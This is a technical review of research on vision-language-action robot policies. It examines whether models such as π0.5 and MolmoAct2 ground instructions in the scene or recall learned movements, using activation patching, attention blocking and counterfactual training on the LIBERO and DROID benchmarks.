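The best evidence that instructions can determine which task a model performs comes from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks use the same arrangement of objects. X-VLA succeeds in 94 percent of runs with the correct prompt, 10 percent with an empty one, and 4 to 10 percent when the prompt names the wrong object. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports the same pattern when the prompt is a random sentence. The table gives success rates on the original task, in percent.

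| Suite | π0.5, original | π0.5, random nouns | π0.5, random sentence | GR00T N1.7, original | GR00T N1.7, random nouns | GR00T N1.7, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 53.2 |
| Object | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 |
| Long | 92.4 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 59.6 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 |

A policy that did the same task in every LIBERO-Goal run would succeed in 10 percent of them, so π0.5's 11.7 percent success rate without the correct instruction is about what guessing would achieve. With the correct instruction, its success rate rises to 98.0 percent, so the scene cannot be determining the task.

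The high scores with random nouns are weak evidence that the policies ignore object names, because the replacement covered only a list of 45 nouns. The list contains "basket" but not "ketchup", "milk", "alphabet soup", "orange juice" or "salad dressing", so half of the LIBERO-Object instructions kept the name of their target. "Stove" is missing too, which leaves a strong clue in several LIBERO-Goal instructions. The target replacements are much better evidence of the shortcut, because they always named a different object that was in the scene.

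These policies therefore rely on the scene shortcut where training linked a scene to one task, but the same models depend on the instruction where one scene served several tasks. Even then, success does not require binding words to objects in the picture. The objects in LIBERO-Goal stay in nearly the same places, so a policy could just learn which of ten movements goes with which of ten sentences.

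## The view that the instruction recalls a learned movement

On the fourth view, a policy that has learned one movement for each of ten sentences uses the instruction to select a movement, not to find anything on the table. "Pick up the banana" calls up the movement that was paired with those words in training. The camera may help the arm carry out the movement, but it has little influence on which one the policy chooses.

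*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* contrasts this policy with one that looks for the object. Leaving out randomness, with *s* for the scene, ℓ for the instruction, *a* for the movement and *f* for the part of the policy that produces it:

$$\text{grounded policy:}\quad a = f\big(g(r(\ell),\, s)\big), \qquad\qquad \text{lookup policy:}\quad a = f\big(k(\ell)\big)$$

In the grounded policy, *r*(ℓ) is what the words refer to, and *g* finds it in the scene. In the lookup policy, *k*(ℓ) is the training instruction closest to ℓ in the model's own representation. If "grab the banana" is closest to "pick up the banana", the arm performs the movement for that sentence, even if the banana is now somewhere else. The paper calls this failure instruction-action binding, meaning that the words are bound to a stored movement instead of an object in the picture.

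Ordinary training data allow a policy to choose a learned movement from the instruction alone. The demonstrations for each LIBERO instruction contain a narrow range of movements, so such a policy can fit them almost perfectly. *LangForce* makes a parallel argument about scenes, that the instruction is redundant when a scene has only one task. In three of the four suites, each instruction has a narrow range of movements and each scene has only one task. A policy can therefore fit those demonstrations about equally well by using the scene alone, using the instruction alone, or connecting the instruction to the scene. We can't tell from either argument which of these a policy learns.

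### What each view predicts

Suppose that in every recording of "pick up the banana", the banana was on the right and the apple on the left. The recordings of "pick up the apple" come from another table, where the apple was at the back.

| Test on the banana table | The scene picks the task | The instruction recalls a place | The instruction picks out the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the fruits, keep "pick up the banana" | Right, to the apple | Right, to the apple | Left, to the banana |
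| Keep the fruits, ask for the apple | Right, to the banana | To the back, where there is no fruit | Left, to the apple |
| Keep the fruits, give no instruction | Right, to the banana | No particular place | No particular place |

Changing the request is the only test that cleanly separates the scene view from the recall view, and it works only if the two fruits were in different places during training. Using an empty instruction is a weaker test because it is unlike the instructions the policy was trained on.

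### What the arm does when the task changes

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tested the official π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 models on LIBERO-PRO. The benchmark's released code gave policies the old instruction while scoring them on the new task, so the team corrected it before testing. Uncorrected results exaggerate the scene shortcut, because a policy that never receives the new instruction will appear to ignore it. The table shows π0.5's percentage success rates after the correction.

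| Suite | Original task | Reworded instruction | New appearance | Positions swapped | New request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

Performance falls most when the task needs a different movement. The tasks are feasible, since a scripted program given every object's position completed 90 of 100 runs with a new request on LIBERO-Object.

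To see what π0.5 did instead, an annotator watched 381 further runs and compared each with the original task, the requested task and the other training tasks. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of these runs and agreed with the first 91 percent of the time on whether the arm had followed a familiar task. The table covers most of the changes.

| Suite and change | Runs | Original task | Another training task | Follows the change |
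|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal, new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Goal, new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Goal, several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Long, new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 |
| Long, new destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial, new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Spatial, new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Object, positions swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 |
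| Object, target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 |

Across all 381 runs, 69 percent (264) followed a familiar task or a mixture of familiar tasks, and only 4 percent had no coherent movement. In 200 of the 264 familiar runs, the arm did the original task, which both the recall view and the scene view predict. Only the 59 runs in which the arm switched to another training task clearly favour recall, and 44 of them come from LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks share one scene, so the scene can't determine which task the arm does.

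The LIBERO-Object runs also show that the policy doesn't replay a fixed path. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. In nine more runs, they swapped the target with another object, then moved that object by 10 cm. The arm went to the wrong object all nine times, but at its new position. In Grant and colleagues' real-robot test, the arm did return to the old position, but only when they overwrote the action tokens just before the output.

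### Which training instruction is closest?

The idea that the policy looks up a learned movement can explain either result when the instruction is changed. If the arm keeps doing the original task, a proponent can say the new instruction was still closest to the original one, and if the arm switches tasks, that it was closer to another instruction from training. Testing this idea therefore requires a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on what the arm did.

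*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examines the final-layer keys and values that π0.5's action tokens read. For 45 LIBERO-Goal runs in which the arm had switched to another training task, the researchers computed these keys and values with the changed instruction and with each of the ten training instructions, using the same picture. They then ranked the training instructions by the cosine distance between their keys and values and those for the changed instruction. The task that the arm performed ranked first in 34 runs and in the top three in 43. Ranking by shared words alone put it first in 22, so the keys and values predict the arm's task better than the wording does.

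The researchers selected runs that had already switched, so this result shows which movement π0.5 tends to recall when it recalls one, but not how often that happens.

### Restoring a task without its instruction

The earliest evidence for stored movements comes from Li (2025), in *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0 using Text Latent*, a study later published at IJCAI-26 as *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Tasks*. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of a task, recorded the states of the instruction tokens at every layer, and averaged them over all *N* time steps:

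$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h^{\text{text}}(n)$$

The average *T*, which Li calls a text latent, has a separate vector for each token position and layer. Li then replaced the instruction with spaces and added *T* to the states of those tokens while the policy ran. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What π0 receives | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 98 | 95 | 97 |
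| Spaces only | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Spaces plus the text latent | 94 | 82 | 81 |
| A prompt decoded from the latent's first layer | 92 | 66 | 98 |

Li decoded the prompts by replacing each vector with the nearest entry in the model's vocabulary. The results are mostly unreadable strings, though some contain a telling word such as "stove". Someone could therefore give π0 commands that a human reader would not understand.

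The latents contain enough information to restore a task, but it is less clear what that information is. In π0, the instruction tokens can attend to the image, and the objects in the demonstrations were always in nearly the same places. A latent may therefore encode an object's name, its location or a cue for a whole movement, and any of these would restore the task in its familiar scene.

### Joining two movements

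π0 can place cream cheese in a bowl, and it can place the bowl on a cabinet, but it usually fails to place the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li built 20 such tasks, called libero-ood, in which the arm has learned to reach both places but has never made the trip between them. Blending two text latents solves most of them. With $T_1$ for the task that supplies the grasp, $T_2$ for the one that supplies the destination, and α rising from 0 to 1 during the run, Li's formula simplifies to

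$$h^{\text{text}} \leftarrow h^{\text{text}} + (1 - 2\alpha)\,(T_1 - T_2)$$

At the start, this adds the cream cheese task and subtracts the cabinet task. The effect shrinks to zero halfway through and then reverses. The policy still receives the actual request unless the table indicates otherwise.

| What π0 receives | Goal-based tasks | Spatial-based tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 2% | 16% | 9% |
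| First task's instruction, then the second's | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| The request plus blended latents | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| Spaces plus blended latents | 33% | 18% | 25% |

Without help, three other policies did no better than 21 percent. Li concludes that π0 has separate skills that it can't combine by itself. The 69 percent score from switching instructions halfway, a method that needs no access to the model's states, supports this. But in both methods a person chooses the two tasks, their order and when to switch, so the person does the part that requires understanding the request. The 83 percent score shows how well π0 can carry out a plan made of familiar tasks.

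*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) reports the same weakness in four models. They did much worse on five new combinations of objects and destinations in LIBERO-Goal, although the demonstrations covered every skill involved and the new instructions reused familiar phrases.

### Names that stand for places

In four libero-ood tasks, Li put a new object in a familiar object's old place. In one, orange juice stood where the wine bottle used to be, and the bottle stood within reach at the cream cheese's old place. When Li ran π0 with the latents and word embeddings from the wine bottle task, the arm picked up the juice. This approach succeeded 85 percent of the time over the four tasks. Li concludes that π0 associates object names with fixed places, a failure he calls spatial overfitting.

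However, the latents came from demonstrations with the bottle in its old place. If the word tokens had picked up that location from the images, the latents would have carried it into the new scene. The juice test therefore can't show whether the location came from the name alone or from the images.

Li's other tests use no latents. In LIBERO-Object, five tasks have their target in the centre and five have it in the top-right corner. Li used the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for all the central targets and "pick up the alphabet soup" for all those in the corner. In another test, he kept the ordinary instructions and moved the targets.

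| Success rate | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two instructions for all ten tasks | 94% | 86% | 99% | 90% |
| Targets moved to other places | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT's 99 percent is weak evidence about recall, because the model does almost as well on this suite with no instruction. π0 succeeds in only 28 percent of runs with a blank prompt, so the wrong name does help it. π0 may use the name to find the right place, or it may just need a familiar sentence. Asking for a corner object in a scene with a central target would distinguish these explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' version of that test, π0 went to the place where the newly named object had been during training.

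LIBERO-Object has only two target places, so each object shares its place with four of the other nine. When researchers ask for one of those four, the arm would go to the same spot under both the recall view and the scene view. Recall may therefore explain some of the runs in *Encoded but Not in Control* in which π0.5 went for the original object, although shared places alone can't easily explain so strong a tendency.

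The problem may extend beyond LIBERO. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) uses a benchmark with more random object placement and also reports that success drops sharply as an object's region of the table stops predicting which object it is.

### Training the same words with different scenes

If recall survives because each instruction always needs the same movement, the remedy is to show the policy scenes in which it needs another one. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* calls its version Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). The researchers mirror a LIBERO scene, mirror the recorded path of the gripper, replay that path in the simulator, and keep the new demonstration if it succeeds. The instruction stays the same. ECT also trains each original demonstration together with its counterpart in one update, by adding their ordinary imitation losses *L*:

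$$L_{\text{ECT}} = L(s, \ell, a) + L(s', \ell, a')$$

Here *s′* and *a′* are the changed scene and movement. The picture must also make clear which movement is needed. In LIBERO-Object, front-to-back mirroring left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture, and success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. Left-to-right mirroring, or an added shift, avoided this.

The main comparison keeps π0.5's language model frozen and averages results over three training runs. The table gives success rates in percent, with ordinary training before the arrow and ECT after it.

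| Suite | Positions swapped | New request |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 → 74.4 | 22.3 → 22.1 |
| Object | 38.3 → 70.8 | 23.0 → 31.3 |
| Goal | 41.3 → 55.5 | 20.6 → 35.7 |
| Long | 12.7 → 34.7 | 19.5 → 22.5 |

Most of the gain with swapped positions comes from the new demonstrations, and training on them in pairs adds 2 to 5 points on three suites. Using all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them left success with swapped positions about the same on three suites and lowered it on LIBERO-Object. On Calvin, whose recordings already contain the same instructions in different scenes, pairing alone raised the share of runs that completed all five tasks from 58 to 76 percent.

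The researchers then trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations with a real UR5e arm, which had to put a named object in a box. One version was trained on demonstrations from a single layout, and the others on the same number spread over four layouts.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| New positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
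| New object at new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

For the swapped cans, the researchers replaced both four-layout models with versions trained the same way but without the layout that matches the swap. These results are strong evidence that the models fail to reach new positions because of the demonstrations, not because they lack motor skill.

ECT does less to reduce the scene shortcut. Outside LIBERO-Goal, each mirrored scene still belongs to a single task, so a policy could fit the new data without using the instruction. This may be why the gains are smaller for new requests. When the instruction named a new destination in LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 completed the original placement in 3 of 30 runs after ECT, down from 29. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object. Every training instruction in that suite names the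 same black bowl, so the policy can fit those demonstrations without using the object's name.

### What a swapped prefix carries with it

The most direct experimental support for the recall view comes from swapping prefixes between tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tested π0.5 on 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks, with four runs per pair, and replaced the prefix with the other task's every time the policy planned new actions. The arm went to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs and never completed the original task, which it had completed in all 200 control runs. A similar swap in GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 runs. Neither model ever completed the other task, as one would expect if the model has to work from a picture that never changes.

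The result shows that the prefix can determine where the arm goes, but a policy that binds words to objects could behave the same way. The new prefix contains the other task's first picture as well as its instruction, so such a policy would find the named object in that picture, in its training position, and send the arm there.

The swap also can't show which tokens carried the goal, because it replaces the image and instruction tokens together, and in π0.5 each group has already attended to the other. The goal could have been in the image patches showing the banana, in the word "banana", or in both.

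Most pairs gave the same result in all four runs. π0.5 was redirected every time in 25 pairs and never in 21. The paper doesn't test whether shared target places caused the failures, but they might explain many of them, because a movement recalled from a task with the same target place would take the arm back to the original object.

In a narrower experiment on the 45 LIBERO-Goal runs, the researchers replaced the final-layer prefix with one computed from the same picture and a different training instruction. The resulting change in the planned movement matched the new task's demonstrations better than those of other tasks (average cosine similarity 0.44 against 0.18). The instruction must have caused that change, but it may have done so through the image tokens, which already carried information from it. The objects were also in their usual places, where recall and binding lead to the same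 movement.

On recorded frames from the UR5e, the team swapped either the instruction or the visual part of the prefix. Swapping the instruction redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping the visual part did so in about a fifth. The proportions were similar in all three models tested, including the two ECT models. A model can therefore respond strongly to the instruction and still perform well at new positions. Separating recall from binding, and finding the tokens responsible, would require moving the named object away from its training position and replacing the image and instruction tokens separately.

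## Which tokens carry the target in robot policies

In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues patched image and word tokens separately to find out which ones hold the target in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They recorded 13 pairs of household objects on a table in the standard set-up of DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. Each pair appears in two layouts, with left and right swapped, and the instruction can ask for either object. This gives 52 inputs in which where the arm should go depends on both the picture and the words.

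### Swapping the objects, the request or both

Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction is "pick up the apple". Without a patch, the arm goes left. Swann and colleagues then paste in states from a second run, the donor, which differs in the instruction, the layout or both. The arm's direction now depends on whether the pasted states carry the layout *V*, the requested object *S* or the target's place *G*.

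| Comparison | Donor run | Donor's arm goes | Patch carries *V* | Patch carries *S* | Patch carries *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: layout and request change | Banana left, apple right, "banana" | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| B: only the request changes | Apple left, banana right, "banana" | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| C: only the layout changes | Banana left, apple right, "apple" | Right | Right | Left | Right |

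In every row, two of the variables predict the same movement, so no single comparison can identify what a patch carries, but the three together can. The arm stays on the left only in row A if the patch carries *G*, only in B if it carries *V*, and only in C if it carries *S*.

The most surprising prediction is for comparison A, where both runs head left without the patch. Pasting the donor's state at "banana" into the recipient should send the arm right, because the recipient's banana is on the right. If the arm does go right, the patch cannot have transferred a destination.

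The outcome measure is the shift score *E*, which is 0 when the arm keeps its original path and 1 when it follows the path to the other object. To see how it works, reduce each path to its end point, in centimetres. The unpatched arm ends at (−20, 50) over the apple, the reference run ends at (20, 50) over the banana, and the patched arm ends at (8, 56):

$$E = \frac{(28,\,6)\cdot(40,\,0)}{40^2} = \frac{1120}{1600} = 0.7$$

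The patch moved the arm 70 percent of the way to the banana. The extra 6 cm forward doesn't count, because *E* measures only movement along the line between the two reference paths. A patch that made the arm stop 10 cm short of the apple would therefore score 0. When Swann and colleagues patched the connections to the action expert, they also measured displacement in all directions to check for such effects, and the same layers stood out.

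Each published value for the backbone is an average over 416 patches, with eight noise seeds for each donor and recipient. An average of 0.5 could mean that the arm moved halfway every time or all the way half the time.

### Layout and request come first, the place later

In the early layers, image tokens carry the layout. In comparisons A and C, patching the image tokens from the most influential camera brings *E* close to 1 in these layers, and the effect declines in deeper ones. That camera is the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot, and the external camera viewing the table in MolmoAct2.

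The object's name carries the target. In all three models, pasting an early state of "banana" into the apple run can redirect the arm to the banana, even in comparison A, where the arm in the donor run was heading left. In MolmoAct2, pasting the noun has little effect in comparison C, where both runs name the same object. This is consistent with the token encoding which fruit to fetch but not yet where it is. The noun's influence also weakens in deeper layers.

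Deeper in the network, the text tokens carry the target's location. In comparison C, both runs contain exactly the same words, but pasting the text tokens from one run into the other sends the arm towards the other object. Pasting them would change nothing if they held only the object's name, or a place recalled from that name. The tokens must have taken the location from the current picture, so the recall view cannot explain this result, at least for these scenes.

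A similar order appears in VLMs that answer questions about relative positions. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), patching restored the right answer after two objects had swapped places. It worked first at the tokens describing the scene, then at the object's mention in the question, and finally at the last token.

*G* is a simplification, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. The states could contain an explicit coordinate or a partly formed plan for moving there, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two because it uses only two possible places. It also provides little evidence of how precisely the states encode the location, since a state that encoded only "the one on the right" would pass every comparison without specifying where the gripper should close.

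### The location sits in unremarkable words

For MolmoAct2, the researchers looked for the smallest group of text tokens that keeps at least 75 percent of the effect of patching all the text in comparison C. They searched 79 text tokens, leaving out those that encode the robot's state.

At layer 18 of 36, four tokens were enough to keep 89 percent of the effect: the object's name, the full stop after the instruction, the "The" that follows it, and the first "the" in "the current state of the robot". At layers 19 to 21, the smallest groups had 10 or 11 tokens, including words from the fixed question about what action to take. At layer 22, the final readout token and four tokens at sentence boundaries kept 77 percent. The readout token's effect is strongest around layers 22 and 23.

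Most of these tokens have no meaning that would help locate a banana. They come after the image and the object's name, so they can attend to both, and the model appears to store the object's location in them. Under the word-token view, the location should collect at the object's name or at later text positions. In MolmoAct2, patching the name alone has little effect in comparison C, so the location collects mainly at the later positions.

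Other tokens may also carry the target. The search adds tokens one at a time and stops when the group reaches the threshold, so it would leave out a token that duplicates information in the chosen ones. The groups kept between 72 and 90 percent of the effect on three noise seeds that the search had not used, so they are not specific to one seed.

### π0.5 also keeps the place in its image tokens

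In comparison B, both runs use the same picture. Patching the image tokens has no effect in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, where those tokens cannot attend to the instruction. In the same comparison, patching π0.5's image tokens from the intermediate layers redirects the arm. This patch also works in comparison C but has no effect in comparison A, as *G* predicts.

Marking the requested object's image tokens would produce this pattern. Each image token belongs to a particular part of the picture, so marking the banana's tokens as "requested" also indicates where the banana is. But Swann and colleagues patched the image tokens as a group, so the pattern could also arise in other ways. For instance, π0.5 could write the target's location into background tokens across the whole picture.

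Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the change is local. They replaced only the object's name in the instruction and measured how much the image tokens' keys and values changed. In π0.5, the keys on the two objects involved changed more than those elsewhere in the image in all ten tasks, by a median factor of 1.6 to 1.9, depending on the layers. In π0, the keys on the objects changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much as those elsewhere. Both models have a bidirectional prefix, so the attention mask alone doesn't explain the local change in π0.5. The measurement also doesn't show whether the action tokens use that change.

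Text tokens carry the place in π0.5 too, but patching cannot easily separate their role from that of the image tokens. After a patch at one layer, the rest of the backbone runs normally, so image tokens can attend to the patched text at the next layer, and the arm may then respond to the image tokens. The reverse can happen after an image patch. In MolmoAct2, a text patch can spread only to later text positions, so the evidence that text tokens carry the place is clearer there.

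### A narrow band of layers feeds the action expert

The action tokens of π0.5 can read the whole prefix in each of the expert's 18 layers, according to *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026). To find out which of these connections affect the movement, Swann and colleagues replaced what the expert receives at one connection and left the backbone unchanged. In all three models, most of the effect comes from one to three neighbouring layers in the middle to late part of the network, which they call the action-conditioning interface. The effect peaks at layer 24 of 36 in MolmoBot, and for π0.5 they settled on layers 14 to 16, counting from 0.

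Some information also passes outside the band. When the researchers patched every connection except the strongest ones, the effect fell substantially but did not disappear.

In comparison A, patching the interface barely moves the arm, with *E* staying within ±0.022. This would happen if the interface carried only the target's place, which is the same in both runs. It would also happen if the interface carried the layout and the request separately, because these patches replace all tokens at once. The expert would then receive "banana" together with the layout that has the banana on the left, and would still go left.

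The researchers therefore patched the image tokens, the noun and the text separately in the backbone at the same layers. If the expert still had to combine the layout and the request, replacing only one of them in comparison A should send the arm to the right. This replacement changed *E* by at most 0.05, while comparisons B and C produced effects between 0.42 and 0.88 at those layers. The backbone has therefore already combined the layout and the request before the expert reads it.

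This also strengthens the objection to Grant and colleagues' replay experiments, because the expert has already read most of what determines the target by the time it reaches the layers they overwrote.

### Training with only three connections

If the interface supplies what the expert needs, a policy should work without the other connections. Swann and colleagues trained restricted versions of MolmoBot and tested them on the same 3,000 simulated pick-and-place episodes, set in houses not in the training data. They also fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 on DROID and compared them on a real arm.

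| Policy | Backbone layers that the expert can read | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | All 36 | 46.9% of 3,000 |
| MolmoBot | 23–25 | 46.7% of 3,000 |
| MolmoBot | 12 | 17.8% of 3,000 |
| π0.5 | All 18 | 64 of 100 |
| π0.5 | 14–16 | 67 of 100 |

With 3,000 episodes per version, chance alone would produce differences of a point or two, so the restricted MolmoBot is at most slightly worse. The π0.5 comparison has too few episodes to rule out a ten-point difference.

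The low score for layer 12, compared with the high score for layers 23 to 25, shows that not every layer works well, even after training has adapted to it. Layer 12 comes before the layers where MolmoAct2, whose internal pattern closely matches MolmoBot's, stores the object's location in its text tokens. So an expert that can read only layer 12 would probably have to find the object largely by itself.

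A network trained with three connections can learn to move information into those layers, so its success doesn't show that the original MolmoBot ignores the other 33. The evidence for the original model comes from the patching results, which cover only the first moment of an episode. The retrained versions add evidence from whole tasks, including grasping, placing and stacking.

The restriction also saves time. In MolmoBot, the delay before each chunk of movements falls from 311 to 209 milliseconds, almost entirely because the action expert has less to compute. In π0.5, the estimated saving in computation is only 5 percent, because its action expert reads keys and values that the backbone has already computed.

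### Cutting the routes in π0.5

Patching can show that a group of tokens carries the target, but the policy may not need that group if others carry it too. Shi and colleagues tested what π0.5 and OpenVLA need by blocking attention in all layers while the robot attempted LIBERO tasks. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent.

| What the model can no longer do | Goal | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 |
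|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| Action tokens read text | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 |
| Action tokens read the image | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image and text tokens read each other | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| Image and text tokens read each other, and action tokens read text | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 |

π0.5 needs the instruction on LIBERO-Goal, yet it still succeeds in 96.5 percent of runs when its action tokens cannot attend to any text tokens. The instruction must therefore reach the action tokens through the image tokens, and on this suite that route is enough by itself.

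The next cut stops the text and image tokens from exchanging information but still gives the action tokens access to both. Success on LIBERO-Goal falls to 11.5 percent, which is close to guessing. The action expert apparently cannot match the text to the image itself, which agrees with the patching result that binding is complete before the expert reads the backbone. Alternatively, text and image tokens that have never exchanged information might be too unfamiliar for the expert to use.

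With both cuts in place, the instruction cannot affect the movement, but π0.5 still completes 70.5 percent of the runs on LIBERO-Spatial. That rate shows how often the scene is enough without an instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* gave π0.5 an empty prompt instead and reports success rates within three points of those in the last row on every suite except LIBERO-Object, where π0.5 did about 11 points better with the empty prompt than after the cuts. Because the two interventions are so different, their agreement on the other suites is good evidence that the figures reflect the scene shortcut and not some peculiarity of the cuts.

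Direct access to the words seems to help mainly on LIBERO-Object. When image and text cannot mix, π0.5 succeeds there in 71.5 percent of runs if the action tokens can read the text and in 46.0 percent if they can't. On LIBERO-Spatial, the gap is only 6.5 points. The words could help π0.5 find the object or recall where it usually stands. These results can't distinguish the two because the LIBERO layouts were unchanged.

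*Encoded but Not in Control* measured a fairly small direct contribution from the instruction tokens in π0.5 and gave this as one reason the instruction has so little control. The LIBERO-Goal result weakens that explanation, because the instruction can determine which of ten tasks the arm does even when its direct contribution is zero.

### What the exchange cut leaves open

The cut between image and text tokens stops each from reading the other, so π0.5 might fail on LIBERO-Goal because its image tokens cannot read the words, because its text tokens cannot read the picture, or both. Success without direct access to the text shows that image tokens can deliver the instruction, but other tokens may have matched it to the object. A text token could first read the banana's location from the picture, and the image tokens could then read it from the text token.

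Another limit is that every object in LIBERO-Goal is in nearly its usual place, so the image tokens might encode only which of ten learned tasks to carry out. Swann and colleagues' results with swapped layouts are better evidence that π0.5's image tokens contain a location computed from the current scene. Connecting the two results would require moving the objects and then blocking each direction separately, as Zhang and colleagues do.

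### The odd figures on LIBERO-10

On LIBERO-10, stopping the exchange between image and text tokens reduces success to zero, but also cutting the action tokens' access to the text raises it to 71.5 percent. Lost information can't explain the drop to zero, because the policy has even less information with both cuts. Text tokens that lack information from the image seem to harm the policy, perhaps because the expert never received such states in training. It is unclear why this happens on LIBERO-10 but not on LIBERO-Object, where the same text tokens help.

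The drop to 39.0 percent without direct access to text is also hard to interpret as a loss of the instruction. Shi and colleagues separated the instruction's words from the start marker before them and the newline after them:

| What π0.5's action tokens can no longer read | Success on LIBERO-10 | Average over the four suites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| The instruction's words | 86.0% | 95.6% |
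| The start marker and the newline | 57.5% | 88.4% |
| All text | 39.0% | 83.1% |

Hiding two tokens with no content does far more harm than hiding the instruction. These positions may act as readout tokens that collect a summary of the task. But the start marker also receives 28 to 45 percent of the attention from each group of tokens. When it is hidden, the softmax spreads that share over the remaining tokens, which could disturb the movement regardless of what the marker contained. The longer LIBERO-10 tasks would give small disturbances more time to add up. Replacing the marker's state with its state from a run with another instruction would help separate these explanations, since it would leave the attention largely intact.

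Shi and colleagues also changed object names in seven LIBERO-10 instructions. Replacing "tomato sauce" with "ketchup" barely changed the success rate (60 percent, against 55 with the original wording), while replacing "moka pot" with "frying pan" reduced success from 75 to 30 percent. They conclude that π0.5 often stays with the task the scene suggests. This is consistent with the 71.5 percent success rate when the instruction had no route, and it makes LIBERO-10 a poor suite for tracing where the instruction goes.

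### OpenVLA needs its text positions

OpenVLA shows almost the reverse pattern. When its action tokens cannot attend to the text, success falls to zero on all four LIBERO suites. When they cannot attend to the image, the policy still succeeds in 44.0 percent of runs on LIBERO-Spatial, 32.5 percent on LIBERO-Object, 16.0 percent on LIBERO-Goal and 1.0 percent on LIBERO-10. π0.5 almost never succeeds when its action tokens are blocked from the image.

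In this condition, OpenVLA's action tokens get all their information about the scene from text positions, so those positions must contain a good deal of visual information. This result is more specific than the finding that OpenVLA fails when its text tokens cannot get information from the image, because it shows that the text tokens hold enough to guide an arm to a bowl and then to a plate, at least in familiar layouts. The scores are still well below the 74 to 75.5 percent that OpenVLA reaches on these three suites without any cut, which suggests that the action tokens normally also take details directly from the image.

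The zero result without text is less informative because that cut removes both the instruction and the fixed question around it, and OpenVLA may not be able to produce valid movements without the question. The researchers tested the instruction's words alone in π0.5, but they don't report the same test for OpenVLA.

### Where both studies agree about π0.5

The blocking and patching studies identify nearly the same layers in π0.5, although they use different tasks and methods. In attention maps from LIBERO, Shi and colleagues find the strongest link between image and action tokens at layer 14, near the layer where removing the image does the most harm. Swann and colleagues' band for π0.5 begins at that layer. The two studies' results for the cameras also agree. The action tokens direct about 19 percent of their attention to the wrist view and 9 percent to the outside view, and patching the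 wrist view has the stronger effect.

Attention weights alone would be weak evidence for either point, since a token can receive much attention and contribute little, but here the results of an intervention agree with them.

Shi and colleagues also tested what π0.5 needs from the picture by painting over the target object in the camera images, either in the background colour or in black. The black version hides the object's label and colours but leaves its silhouette. The table gives success rates in percent, from a separate set of runs with lower starting values on all four suites.

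| Target object in π0.5's images | Goal | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 80.0 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 75.0 |
| Black silhouette | 58.8 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 19.6 |
| Painted in the background colour | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 usually fails when the target is invisible, so it doesn't simply replay a stored path. But on LIBERO-Object it succeeds in 61.6 percent of runs when the target is only a black shape, which shows that something is there but not that it is milk. π0.5 gets the target's rough location from either the scene or the instruction, and the silhouette helps with the grasp. This is consistent with the runs in which the arm followed a target moved by 10 cm but went to the wrong object after a swap.

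### What fine-tuning rearranges

Shi and colleagues also compared each model's internal states at different stages of training. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether two versions of a model arrange the same inputs in the same way. If each row of *X* is the state for one input in the first version, and each row of *Y* is the state for that input in the second, then after centring both:

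$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The score is 1 if the arrangement is the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and low if training has rearranged the inputs. The researchers calculated it separately for the average of the image tokens, of the text tokens and of both.

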